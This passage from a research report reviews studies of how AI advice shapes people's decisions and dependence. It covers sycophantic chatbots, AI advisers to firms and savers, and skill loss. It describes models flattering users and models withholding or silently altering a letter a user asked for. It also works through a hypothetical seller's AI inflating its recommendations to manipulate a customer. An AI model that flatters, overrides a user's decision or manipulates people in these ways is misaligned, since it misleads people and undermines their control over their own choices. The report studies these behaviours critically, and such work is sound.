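The experiments on sycophancy are the most important here because they measured approval and influence in the same people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 chatbots with human advisers. On average, the chatbots endorsed what a user had done 49 per cent more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only cases in which other members had blamed the writer. The chatbots took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them. Nobody had instructed the chatbots to flatter, so their ordinary training had left this bias in place.

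Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The hidden instructions for these chats, given in the preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), required one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. The experimenters therefore set the slant, but the affirming version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial chatbots do without instructions.

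The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after an affirming reply than after a critical one, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rating of the reply's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
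| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already knew what they thought. Even then, people who used the affirming chatbot were more certain that they had been right, less willing to apologise or change, and happier with the advice. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirmation.

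In the second experiment, people who believed an AI system had written the reply rated it lower and trusted it less than people who believed a person had written it, but it changed their judgement just as much. People who thought their adviser was objective were influenced more. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as fair or honest, and labelling its replies as AI-written would not tell them that it agrees with nearly everybody.

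The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried to write one, but readers often took it as agreement. The gap could therefore come from affirmation making people surer, criticism making them less sure, or both. If it came mostly from criticism, the flattering chatbot had little effect compared with no advice, though that would still be a poor result for someone who had asked for a second opinion.

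### When people prefer the advice that misleads them

These experiments collected ratings at the same point in an interaction as training on immediate approval does. A developer who trained a chatbot on these ratings would therefore make it more affirming, even though each rating covers only one reply or short chat. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably already happened.

A modest preference can have a large effect in training. Suppose readers prefer an affirming answer to a critical one 60 per cent of the time. By the formula for reward models given earlier, the affirming answer then leads by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, the best possible policy satisfies

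new odds of affirming = old odds × e^(lead/β).

With β at 0.1, a three-to-two preference among readers would take a chatbot from affirming people half the time to doing so almost every time, at odds of nearly 60 to 1. Developers usually stop training well before this point and reward other qualities too, so real chatbots need not become this one-sided. But the calculation shows why a 9 per cent difference in ratings is not negligible.

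People may have preferred the affirming replies because they enjoyed the agreement, in which case their greater certainty was a side effect. Or the replies may have convinced them that they were right, which then made the replies look like accurate advice. In that case, training would reward the AI for influencing them. A short reward horizon doesn't protect against either effect, and the experiments can't tell the two apart because people answered all the questions after reading the replies.

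The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Readers gave their highest ratings to advice that left out something they needed to know, so real people sometimes reward an omission. If the pump company's head already favours a merger, she could rate a memo more highly if it leaves out her rivals' likely response.

However, people don't always prefer good news. Xu and colleagues found that people considered health summaries more useful when the summaries stressed harms. Training a chatbot on ratings of usefulness might therefore lead it to alarm people about their health while reassuring them about their quarrels.

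Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, conclude from findings like these that developers should stop relying on people's immediate satisfaction and train systems for their long-term well-being. Their account of the problem fits the sycophancy results well. Their solution is risky, though, because rewarding a system for how people feel months later would also reward it for slower kinds of influence, as the case of Bob showed.

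### A few minutes and a ten-year plan

Jakesch et al. and Cheng et al. both questioned participants in the same session as the writing or chat, and did not contact them again. Nobody checked whether the participants who felt less like apologising later apologised. An opinion that moves by a fifth of a standard deviation may move back within hours, once the person has talked to a friend or thought about something else.

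A company's plan is also better protected from selective framing than an opinion in a survey. The head of the pump company works on hers for six weeks, hears from her sales director and must persuade a board. She knows her industry, whereas Jakesch and colleagues chose a topic on which few people would have fixed views. But she is asking about markets she doesn't know, and the health summaries that stressed benefits had the most effect on people new to the topic.

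A brief change of mind can have lasting results if the person acts before it fades. A company head who signs a decades-long factory lease the afternoon she reads a persuasive memo is still bound by it after the memo's effect has faded. Finding out whether people act on AI advice requires trials that follow them afterwards. Laboratory sessions also test only one attempt at persuasion at a time. If she reads forty memos that all favor the same option, each may move her slightly closer to it, or she may learn to discount them, and a single session can't show which.

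## Trials of AI advice on business and life plans

In 2023, researchers gave an AI adviser to half of a group of small-business owners in Kenya and tracked the whole group's sales and profits. The trial resembles the pump maker's situation much more than a laboratory session does, because the owners asked about their own businesses and lived with the results.

### An AI adviser for small firms in Kenya

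In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 owners of small businesses such as fast-food joints, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Half could send unlimited questions over WhatsApp to an assistant built on GPT-4, which answered with three to five practical suggestions. The others received a standard business guide. Hardly anyone seems to have used the guide, so the trial in effect compares AI advice with no new advice. The owners reported their revenue and profits three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began.

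| Business before the trial | Effect of AI access, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | None detected |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8 to 10% lower |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | 15% higher |

The harm to weaker businesses is more certain than the benefit to stronger ones, because the interval for the stronger half includes zero. The two halves also clearly differ, by about 0.27 standard deviations.

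Weaker and stronger owners asked the assistant similar questions and received similar suggestions but acted on different ones, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*. Otis and colleagues had first thought that the weaker owners asked for help with harder problems, but they later dropped this explanation. Weaker owners tended to pick generic advice. About 39 per cent of the weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business, and access to the assistant raised this share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners more often chose ideas that suited their own business. For example, an internet café began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash sold cold sodas to waiting customers, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best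 and Hurts the Rest*.

The advice changed what owners did. Even after the researchers controlled for the wording of an owner's questions, a word that appeared in the assistant's answers was 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in the owner's account of changes to the business. But owners were free to ignore any suggestion, and they must have ignored most of them, since the average user received about two dozen. This freedom helped owners who could tell good suggestions from bad ones, but it did not protect the others from a loss.

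The split is better established than its explanation, which came from exploratory analysis and has already changed once. Two months is also a short time to judge an advertising campaign. Four in five owners had never used generative AI, and today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. A better model might give fewer bad suggestions, but its information about the business would still come only from the owner.

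### Personal advice, two to three weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. In the study, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies.

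About a quarter of people rejected the advice. They were a little more likely to follow it if the chatbot had personal details about them (77.7 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent without). People followed career advice least often of the three topics, at 64.8 per cent. More than 60 per cent followed advice that a grading model had rated as high-stakes because it was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, and people did not become noticeably more careful as the stakes rose.

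These percentages probably overstate how much the chatbot changed people's plans. They rely on people's own reports, and someone who already meant to apply for a new job would count as following advice to apply. But people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests the chatbot did more than repeat their existing intentions. The trial had no group that took the same problems to a friend or thought them over alone, so it can't show what people would have done without the chatbot.

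The advice had no lasting effect on average well-being. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice felt better than those who did not, whether it was about a personal problem or hobbies. This may be because people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. The share of people who developed clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety was similar in each group, at between 6 and 8 per cent.

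This result is reassuring about one short conversation in which a filter replaced harmful replies before anyone saw them. The filter made little difference, since fewer than 1 per cent of participants would have seen a potentially harmful reply without it. But three weeks is too soon to tell whether a change of career was a good idea.

### One pension and two recommendations

People can also follow advice only partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how closely people follow it. They asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw either a risky portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo or a cautious one from GPT-4o, both produced from the same product information, and could revise their own.

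Imagine a line with the cautious portfolio at 0 and the risky one at 1, and let *x* be the position of a person's final portfolio on that line. The share of the difference in advice that reached people's choices is then

average *x* of those shown the risky portfolio − average *x* of those shown the cautious one.

On a scale where 0 means everyone ignored the advice and 1 means everyone copied it, the result was about 0.37. About 81 per cent of people revised their portfolios, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the recommendation, on average about halfway.

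If a company head responded to AI advice as strongly as the savers did, her plan would shift by 37 per cent of the difference between two systems' recommendations. For example, if one system recommended spending $10 million on a factory and another $30 million, her planned spending would differ by $7.4 million depending on which she used. The advice might influence her less than it did the savers, because she has staff and a board to consult and more than a few minutes to decide.

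The savers who saw the risky portfolio took more risk and expected higher returns, but the two groups did not differ detectably in their return per unit of risk. Neither model had anything to gain from a riskier or safer pension, and the savers did not know which model had advised them. A company that replaced one model with the other could change its customers' retirement savings without intending to.

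Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference, but another study suggests that people do pay attention to reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett's *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026) varied how well an AI system justified its advice and found that people seldom adopted poorly justified advice, according to the summary in Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues' *Tailored to you* (2026). Perhaps people reject a visibly bad argument but need little persuasion when a recommendation looks reasonable. If so, checking the reasoning would not protect the pump company's head from a slanted but well-argued memo.

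### Managers' forecasts and strategies

Unlike the pension task, a forecast has a single correct answer. For *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to predict the share price of the chip-maker Nvidia a month ahead. Each first made a private forecast, as Çelebi (2025) describes in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*. They then either consulted ChatGPT or discussed the question with one another. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious and more accurate.

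Discussion with peers is a good comparison because executives would probably ask colleagues otherwise. But the test depends on the price of one stock in one month. If Nvidia had risen sharply, the more optimistic group would have looked more accurate. The executives were free to keep their first forecasts, and ChatGPT gained nothing if they raised them.

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran a larger trial in which 976 managers worked on a strategic problem. All of them first learned the same method for developing a strategy, then worked without AI, with GPT-4o, or with part of Aristotle, a system the researchers had designed around the method. GPT-4o modestly but reliably improved the quality of the strategies, as judged by experts. Aristotle did not improve quality on average, but it helped experienced managers write better strategies without becoming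 overconfident. Highly educated managers became more confident without writing better strategies, especially when they used Aristotle.

These managers kept control of their strategies and could disregard either system. The results are evidence that AI advice can help, but they are limited as a guide to long-term plans because the experts judged the strategies on paper, much as the pump company's head marks her memos, and nobody carried the strategies out. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) has the same limit. It found that language models could generate and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors, but it drew on a start-up accelerator and a competition, where the judges also had to guess which ideas would succeed.

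AI can help with one part of a plan and harm another. In a 2023 experiment by the consulting firm BCG, about 90 per cent of participants did better at devising new products when they used GPT-4. Those who used it to solve a business problem did 23 per cent worse than people without it. Models have improved so much since then that the 23 per cent figure is mainly of historical interest.

How people use an AI system may matter as much as its ability. *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google system that lets students practise realistic business situations with simulated colleagues. Students on summer entrepreneurship courses who used it later wrote business plans that scored significantly higher than those of students with standard AI tools. The results are preliminary, and Google's researchers took part in the trial,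 but the findings suggest that AI can strengthen the judgement that the weaker Kenyan owners lacked.

### The same strategy for different firms

Uniform advice from AI systems matters more as more people use them. A survey cited in *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026) found that 47 per cent of people who founded businesses in 2024 used generative AI, more than twice the share in the previous year.

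Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026), in *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, had seven leading models choose between opposing strategies to see whether their advice was uniform. In one of the seven choices, a firm could offer something distinctive at a higher price or compete on low cost. In another, it could use technology to replace its workers or to support them. The researchers asked each model 50 times, and almost all of the models favoured the same side. The models recommended distinctive products, support for workers, and long-term performance over short-term profit. Only the choice between exploring new markets and exploiting existing ones clearly divided them.

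The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials with different prompts on GPT-5, and as many again with different company descriptions:

| Change | Effect on the share of answers favouring the usual side |
|---|---|
| New prompts, on distinctive products and support for workers | Fell by less than 2% |
| New prompts, on the other five choices | Moved by 22%, up or down |
| Reversing the order of the two options | Fell by 19% |
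| Describing the company | Moved by 11% on average, up or down |

Most of the effect of new prompts came from the order in which they listed the options. Here the order affected the AI adviser, rather than the voters as in the voting models described earlier. A company head who lists a merger before a licensing deal may get a different recommendation from one who lists the licensing deal first, without either knowing that the order mattered.

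Romasanta and colleagues think the models repeat what is popular in business writing, which pays less attention to companies that compete on price than to inventive ones. If so, the bias is a side effect of the texts the models learned from, like the hypothetical tilt towards acquisitions in the pump company example. The researchers did not test this explanation against others, such as the possibility that raters prefer answers with fashionable words. The models' preference for long-term performance also differs from the example of the shrinking research budget, in which every memo favoured visible results. An AI system rewarded for immediate approval does not necessarily favour the short term in its advice.

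The study does not show how often the advice was wrong, because nobody established which strategy was best for each company in the test. It treats insensitivity to circumstances as a fault, and the same answer can hardly suit every firm, since Walmart and Costco prospered by keeping costs low. But no human consultants answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether the models did worse than consultants, who also follow fashions. No manager received the advice either, so the study measures what models recommend and not how their recommendations influence plans.

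When GPT-5 could answer freely, it often recommended pursuing both strategies at once, a habit that forcing a choice had hidden and that can leave a firm doing neither well. Describing the situation more clearly does seem to help in other ways. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, found that resolving ambiguities in a business problem improved AI-assisted decisions, above all in how well they respected the stated constraints. But a system could respect all of a company's constraints and still recommend the fashionable strategy.

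### When a shorter list is a worse one

Counting the options on a list does not show whether the list is good, because an extra option can make it longer without improving it. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) offers a better test because it measured how well the final choices served customers in a simulated market where AI agents shopped for them. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they could see, however many there were, yet they made worse purchases when given more search results. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception in its searching, contacting every business on the list. If AI advisers behave like these agents, a system asked for twenty possible factory sites may not examine all twenty.

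A short list of good options can also mislead. In the economic model in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), an assistant shows each buyer the two products that would serve them best, with the better one first. The buyer may still switch to a worse product because of the alternative shown beside the best one. Similarly, a memo can rank the pump maker's best plan first and still lead her away from it because of the plan included for comparison. The paper also cites a study in which AI suggestions for search queries widened the range of products that people considered and bought, so AI doesn't always narrow people's options.

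*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) concludes that people's choices become less distinctive and less diverse when AI agents choose for them. The agents picked from lists of 150 items, and some first received a description of the person. Less diversity can be harmless, since many people may make the same choice because it is a good one. It matters more for strategy, where a plan can lose value when competitors adopt it. If every pump maker's adviser recommends premium products, the companies that follow the advice will compete for the same customers, and one that chose low costs instead may do best.

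There is some evidence that AI can improve plans without making them more original. The literature review in *Beyond Black Boxes* describes an experiment by Boussioux and colleagues in which people working with AI produced better solutions to a creative problem, but not more original ones.

In Kenya, researchers could compare the changes owners made with how their businesses then performed. Stronger owners with the assistant used about 20 per cent more unusual words, such as "arcade" or "biodegradable", to describe their changes than similar owners without it. Weaker owners with the assistant, if anything, used slightly fewer. The assistant thus seems to have made stronger owners' plans more distinctive and weaker owners' plans more ordinary, and the more ordinary plans went with lower revenue and profits. Unusual words are a rough measure of originality, but in this case the narrower plans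 were probably also worse.

### A chief executive asks ChatGPT

Court records show in unusual detail how a chatbot affected one corporate plan. The games company Krafton bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for $500 million and agreed to pay another $250 million if the studio met financial targets. When the studio's next game looked likely to trigger the payment, Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, used ChatGPT to look for a way to avoid it. According to Fortune (2026), the judge wrote that Kim wanted to "contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy".

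ChatGPT told him that the payment would be "difficult to cancel", according to court documents quoted in HCAMag's *Gaming giant used ChatGPT to plan corporate takeover, court finds*. He complained to colleagues about the contract and, at ChatGPT's suggestion, set up an internal task force. Krafton later dismissed the studio's three leaders and took control of it. In March 2026 the court ruled that this broke the purchase agreement. It reinstated the studio's chief executive and, according to Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, gave the studio extra time to earn the payment. The Next Web (2026) reports that the parties settled that summer.

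Kim already wanted to avoid the payment when he asked ChatGPT, but its advice influenced how he tried to do so. He could have rejected the plan, and he had good reason to. 404 Media's *CEO Asks ChatGPT How to Void $250 Million Contract, Ignores His Lawyers* reports that he was acting against the advice of his own legal team. ChatGPT had no stake in the contract and had given him an accurate warning. Having other advisers did not protect him, because he could choose which advice to follow.

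This case alone can't show how chatbots influence executives in general. The conversations became public because the plan failed and ended in court, and there is no such record when a chatbot talks an executive out of a bad plan.

### Advisers with something to gain

In the trials with real people, no AI system earned a reward when someone took its advice, such as when a Kenyan business owner cut prices on GPT-4's advice or someone changed jobs on GPT-4o's. The systems' influence during the trials was therefore a side effect, though earlier training on approval may have given them habits that made their advice more persuasive. Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed advice more often when the chatbot flattered them, but the study did not deliberately vary the flattery, and its overall measure of sycophancy showed no such link.

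Training on immediate approval could have made the Kenyan assistant's advice worse if the weaker owners had given high ratings to the price cuts and advertising they chose. Nobody collected such ratings, so this is a guess.

An adviser with its own goal could also compensate for people's tendency to follow advice only partway. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a company's AI adviser shifts its recommendation to offset what the user's personal AI has recommended. Participants see the resulting recommendation but don't know it has been adjusted. The adjustment depends partly on the correct answer, so it may help participants, but a seller could use the same technique for its own benefit.

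Suppose a supplier's AI system knows that customers typically move 37 per cent of the way towards its advice, as the pension savers did. A customer plans to spend $10 million, and the supplier wants her to spend $12 million. The system would need to recommend

10 + (12 − 10) / 0.37, or about $15.4 million.

The customer would reject most of the suggested increase and still spend exactly what the supplier wanted. This would work less well if the recommendation were so high that she stopped trusting it or if she got a quote from another supplier.

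## Studies of dependence over weeks and months

The head of the pump company reads forty memos for her first plan and may have read several hundred by the time she writes the next. Even if every memo is accurate, she could become dependent on them, either by getting worse at judging a plan or by becoming less inclined to work one out herself. Her final say would then count for less each year. Researchers have mostly studied these two changes separately. Trials lasting several weeks have measured how much people want to keep using a chatbot, while studies of skill have tested what people can do without AI.

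### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly their replies invited a relationship. The warmest version joked, described feelings and experiences of its own and showed an interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

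The researchers set the warmth with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the network's internal activity as it wrote. If *h* is that activity and *v* is the vector, the network continued from

*h* + λ*v*,

where λ was 1 for the warmest version, 0 for the ordinary model and −1 for the coldest. This let them change the warmth in small, even steps. Participants also could not easily talk the chatbot out of its manner, as they might have done if it had come from written instructions.

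In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more engaging. Developers usually train on ratings of single conversations, and these ratings overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later.

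Attachment did not fade in the same way. People were on average about 6 points sadder when their conversations with the warm versions ended. This sadness increased over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. The warm versions also made people more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

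People's reliance on the chatbot's judgement matters more for planning. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, acted on its advice and used its information. The warm versions raised this score by 2.7 points, although people found them no more helpful than the cold ones. This effect is small and based on self-reports. The topic made more difference. People assigned to talk about their own lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those assigned to political questions, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Part of the gap probably exists because a debate about government policy gives people little advice to act on.

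Training on first-session ratings would make a chatbot warmer and, as a side effect, make people rely on it slightly more. Training on twentieth-session ratings would reduce the advantage of warmth but not remove it, since people still rated the warm versions higher. The effects on engagement and attachment were largest at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5). The typical leading model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on this scale, so ordinary chatbots were already fairly close to that level.

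*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who spent longer on it ended the month with higher scores for emotional dependence, which means distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. But participants chose how long to spend, so becoming attached may have led some of them to use it more. The researchers adjusted for earlier scores, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

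Some participants in the trial received a daily non-personal topic, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Among heavy users, these conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than conversations on topics people chose themselves. The head of the pump company may therefore become attached to the system even if she only asks it about business. However, the average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and dependence scores were very low at the start. Emotional dependence is also not the same as losing the ability to plan, and the trial did not test how well anyone made decisions without ChatGPT.

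### Carrying out a decision that has changed

Chin and colleagues' definition of control includes setting new goals when circumstances change, but an assistant that has spent months helping with an old goal may keep working toward it even after the person has chosen a new one. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what people do when this happens.

In the main experiment, 360 people in the United States imagined managing a $10,000 investment in a start-up. They worked with an assistant on a letter recommending the company to other investors, then learned that its lead investor had withdrawn $6,000. All of them decided to pull out completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment. Yang randomly assigned how the assistant responded.

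| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned the decision first (three versions) | 47 to 60% | 0% | 40 to 53% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change | 12% | 75% | 13% |

When the assistant objected openly, it stopped many people from acting, but everyone who went ahead sent the letter they had asked for. Silently changing the letter stopped hardly anyone, and most people sent a letter different from the one they had asked for. People who received the altered letter were no more likely to feel that the assistant had questioned their decision than people who received the letter they wanted.

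Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment, while 11 still wanted to cancel it. Yang could not tell whether the 34 had noticed the change and agreed with it, or had come to prefer suspension only after sending the letter. Many people may also have been undecided, since 43 per cent of those who received the correct letter said at the end that they would rather suspend.

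The session typically took about 16 minutes, so the experiment does not show what happens after months of use. Yang also wrote the assistant's replies in advance, and participants could ask for changes to the letter but not edit it themselves.

Real models sometimes behave like the scripted assistant, though. In another of Yang's tests, six models discussed a planned stock-market listing with a simulated founder, who then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision. In 45 cases the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one describing a pause or delay instead. Earlier conversation seems to cause this resistance. In a similar test about rehiring an employee, five of the models wrote every letter when asked without any history, but some often refused or stalled after ten rounds of discussion.

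The head of the pump company could have the same problem if she decided to sell the business after two years of memos about expansion. She would probably read a letter to a buyer more carefully than the study's participants, who were paid three dollars, and her lawyers would read it too. But carrying out a plan also takes hundreds of smaller messages, such as notes to suppliers, which get much less attention.

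### What people can do without the AI

Researchers can check whether people lose skills by taking the AI away and testing them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 Americans fraction problems. For the first twelve, about half could use GPT-5, which was preloaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. People who had used AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent solved and 11 per cent skipped among people who had never had it.

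That comparison may exaggerate the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. They ran the experiment again with 667 people and checked everyone's ability before introducing the AI. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71 against 77 per cent), and the difference in skipping was no longer clear. In a further experiment, AI also harmed later reading comprehension.

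How people used the AI may matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Programmers can suffer a similar loss in a more demanding skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers completed a learning task, some of them with AI. The AI users did not finish the task significantly faster, and they scored 17 per cent lower on a later test taken without AI. Developers who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest.

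Liu and colleagues also cite two studies of students. In one, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it, although a version designed as a tutor did less harm. In the other, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting drop in performance.

The developers and students were still learning, so these studies mainly show that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill. They do not show that experts lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover far more people but do not show what those people can do without AI. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across society.

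### Experienced doctors and a missing skill test

The head of the pump company already knows her industry, so studies of experienced professionals are more relevant to her. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies (bowel examinations). After the doctors began using AI, the share of examinations without it in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, according to Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

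The study compared the doctors' results before and after they began using the AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. The extra workload could explain some or all of the decline.

A newer study from Norway found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

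| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results without AI changed significantly between the first and last periods. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. With only 13 doctors, a moderate loss is still possible. For the experienced group, a fall to roughly 23 per cent would be just within the margin of error.

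Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when their unaided results got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A lapse in attention that ends when doctors stop using AI could produce both results. If so, a company head who reads AI memos every week would be like the Polish doctors, because she never stops using the system.

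Colonoscopy is very different from planning a company's strategy. Doctors search for one kind of object and repeat the task hundreds of times, while a company head has to compare unlike options and may write only a few ten-year plans in her life.

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed 42 professionals at a North American hospital system for a year after it introduced an AI system for planning cancer radiation treatment. The AI drafts a plan for where to direct radiation and how much to use, and the staff review and adjust it. They have to balance damage to the tumour against damage to healthy tissue, and several plans may be reasonable.

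Planning became 15 per cent faster, and the plans got slightly better. But the researchers saw that one planner, who used to draw up three or four alternatives by hand, often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. A physicist said the AI's suggestions had all begun to look right to him, even when they were not perfect. By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower or less skilled at planning by hand.

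The drop in the number of alternatives is the finding most relevant to long-term plans, because it shows how agenda-setting can result from convenience. The planner produced fewer options of her own, even though the AI hid none from her. The evidence for lost skill is weaker, mostly interviews and observation, plus an informal exercise in which a couple of staff made a plan without AI and took longer than they once had. Nobody gave the staff a scored test before and after the year.

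Experience also seemed to affect how much staff trusted the AI. Senior doctors became more careful with unusual cases and sometimes ignored the AI's plan, while newer staff sometimes trusted it even when a case was complex. A company head with decades of experience in her industry may still be new to making ten-year plans.

### How dependence could build on itself

Suppose the memos are so useful that the pump company's strategy staff write fewer analyses of their own. With less practice, they become worse at analysis and miss more faults in the memos. The memos then seem more reliable, so the staff depend on them even more.

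There is good evidence that people practice less when AI gives them useful output. The radiation planner drew up fewer alternatives, and in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, most of the people who had AI asked it for answers. The trials with learners also show that less practice can weaken people's ability to work without AI, though the evidence for experienced professionals is mixed.

There is much less evidence that losing skill then makes people worse at checking AI advice. Sánchez reviews experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. Those doctors trusted a bad suggestion at the time, but the experiments do not show that months of AI use had made them worse at catching bad suggestions. In the Kenyan trial, weaker business owners picked worse advice than stronger ones from similar suggestions, but they were weaker before they had the assistant.

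The evidence that weaker checking leads to more reliance is mostly self-reported. One planner said she would struggle to keep up with her cases if the hospital took the AI away. None of these studies followed the same people through the whole loop.

People may also never become dependent on an AI system, because they don't always rely on one that is better than they are. In a trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on a test of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it and 92 per cent for GPT-4 alone.

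A simple calculation shows how a system can seem to improve when only its reader has changed. Let *f* be the share of memos with a serious fault and *c* the share of those faults that the reader catches. Then

faults she sees = *f*·*c*, and faults she misses = *f*·(1 − *c*), both as a share of all memos.

Suppose 10 of the 40 memos have a serious fault. If she catches 80 per cent of the faults, she finds 8 and misses 2. If her skill declines until she catches only 40 per cent, she finds 4 and misses 6. The memos then seem more reliable to her because she finds half as many faults as before, even though she misses three times as many.

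Her marks also become less useful for training, because she now gives good marks to faulty memos she would once have marked down. The short reward horizon gives the system no incentive to cause this slow decline, but if it happens as a side effect, a less careful reader determines the reward for each later memo.

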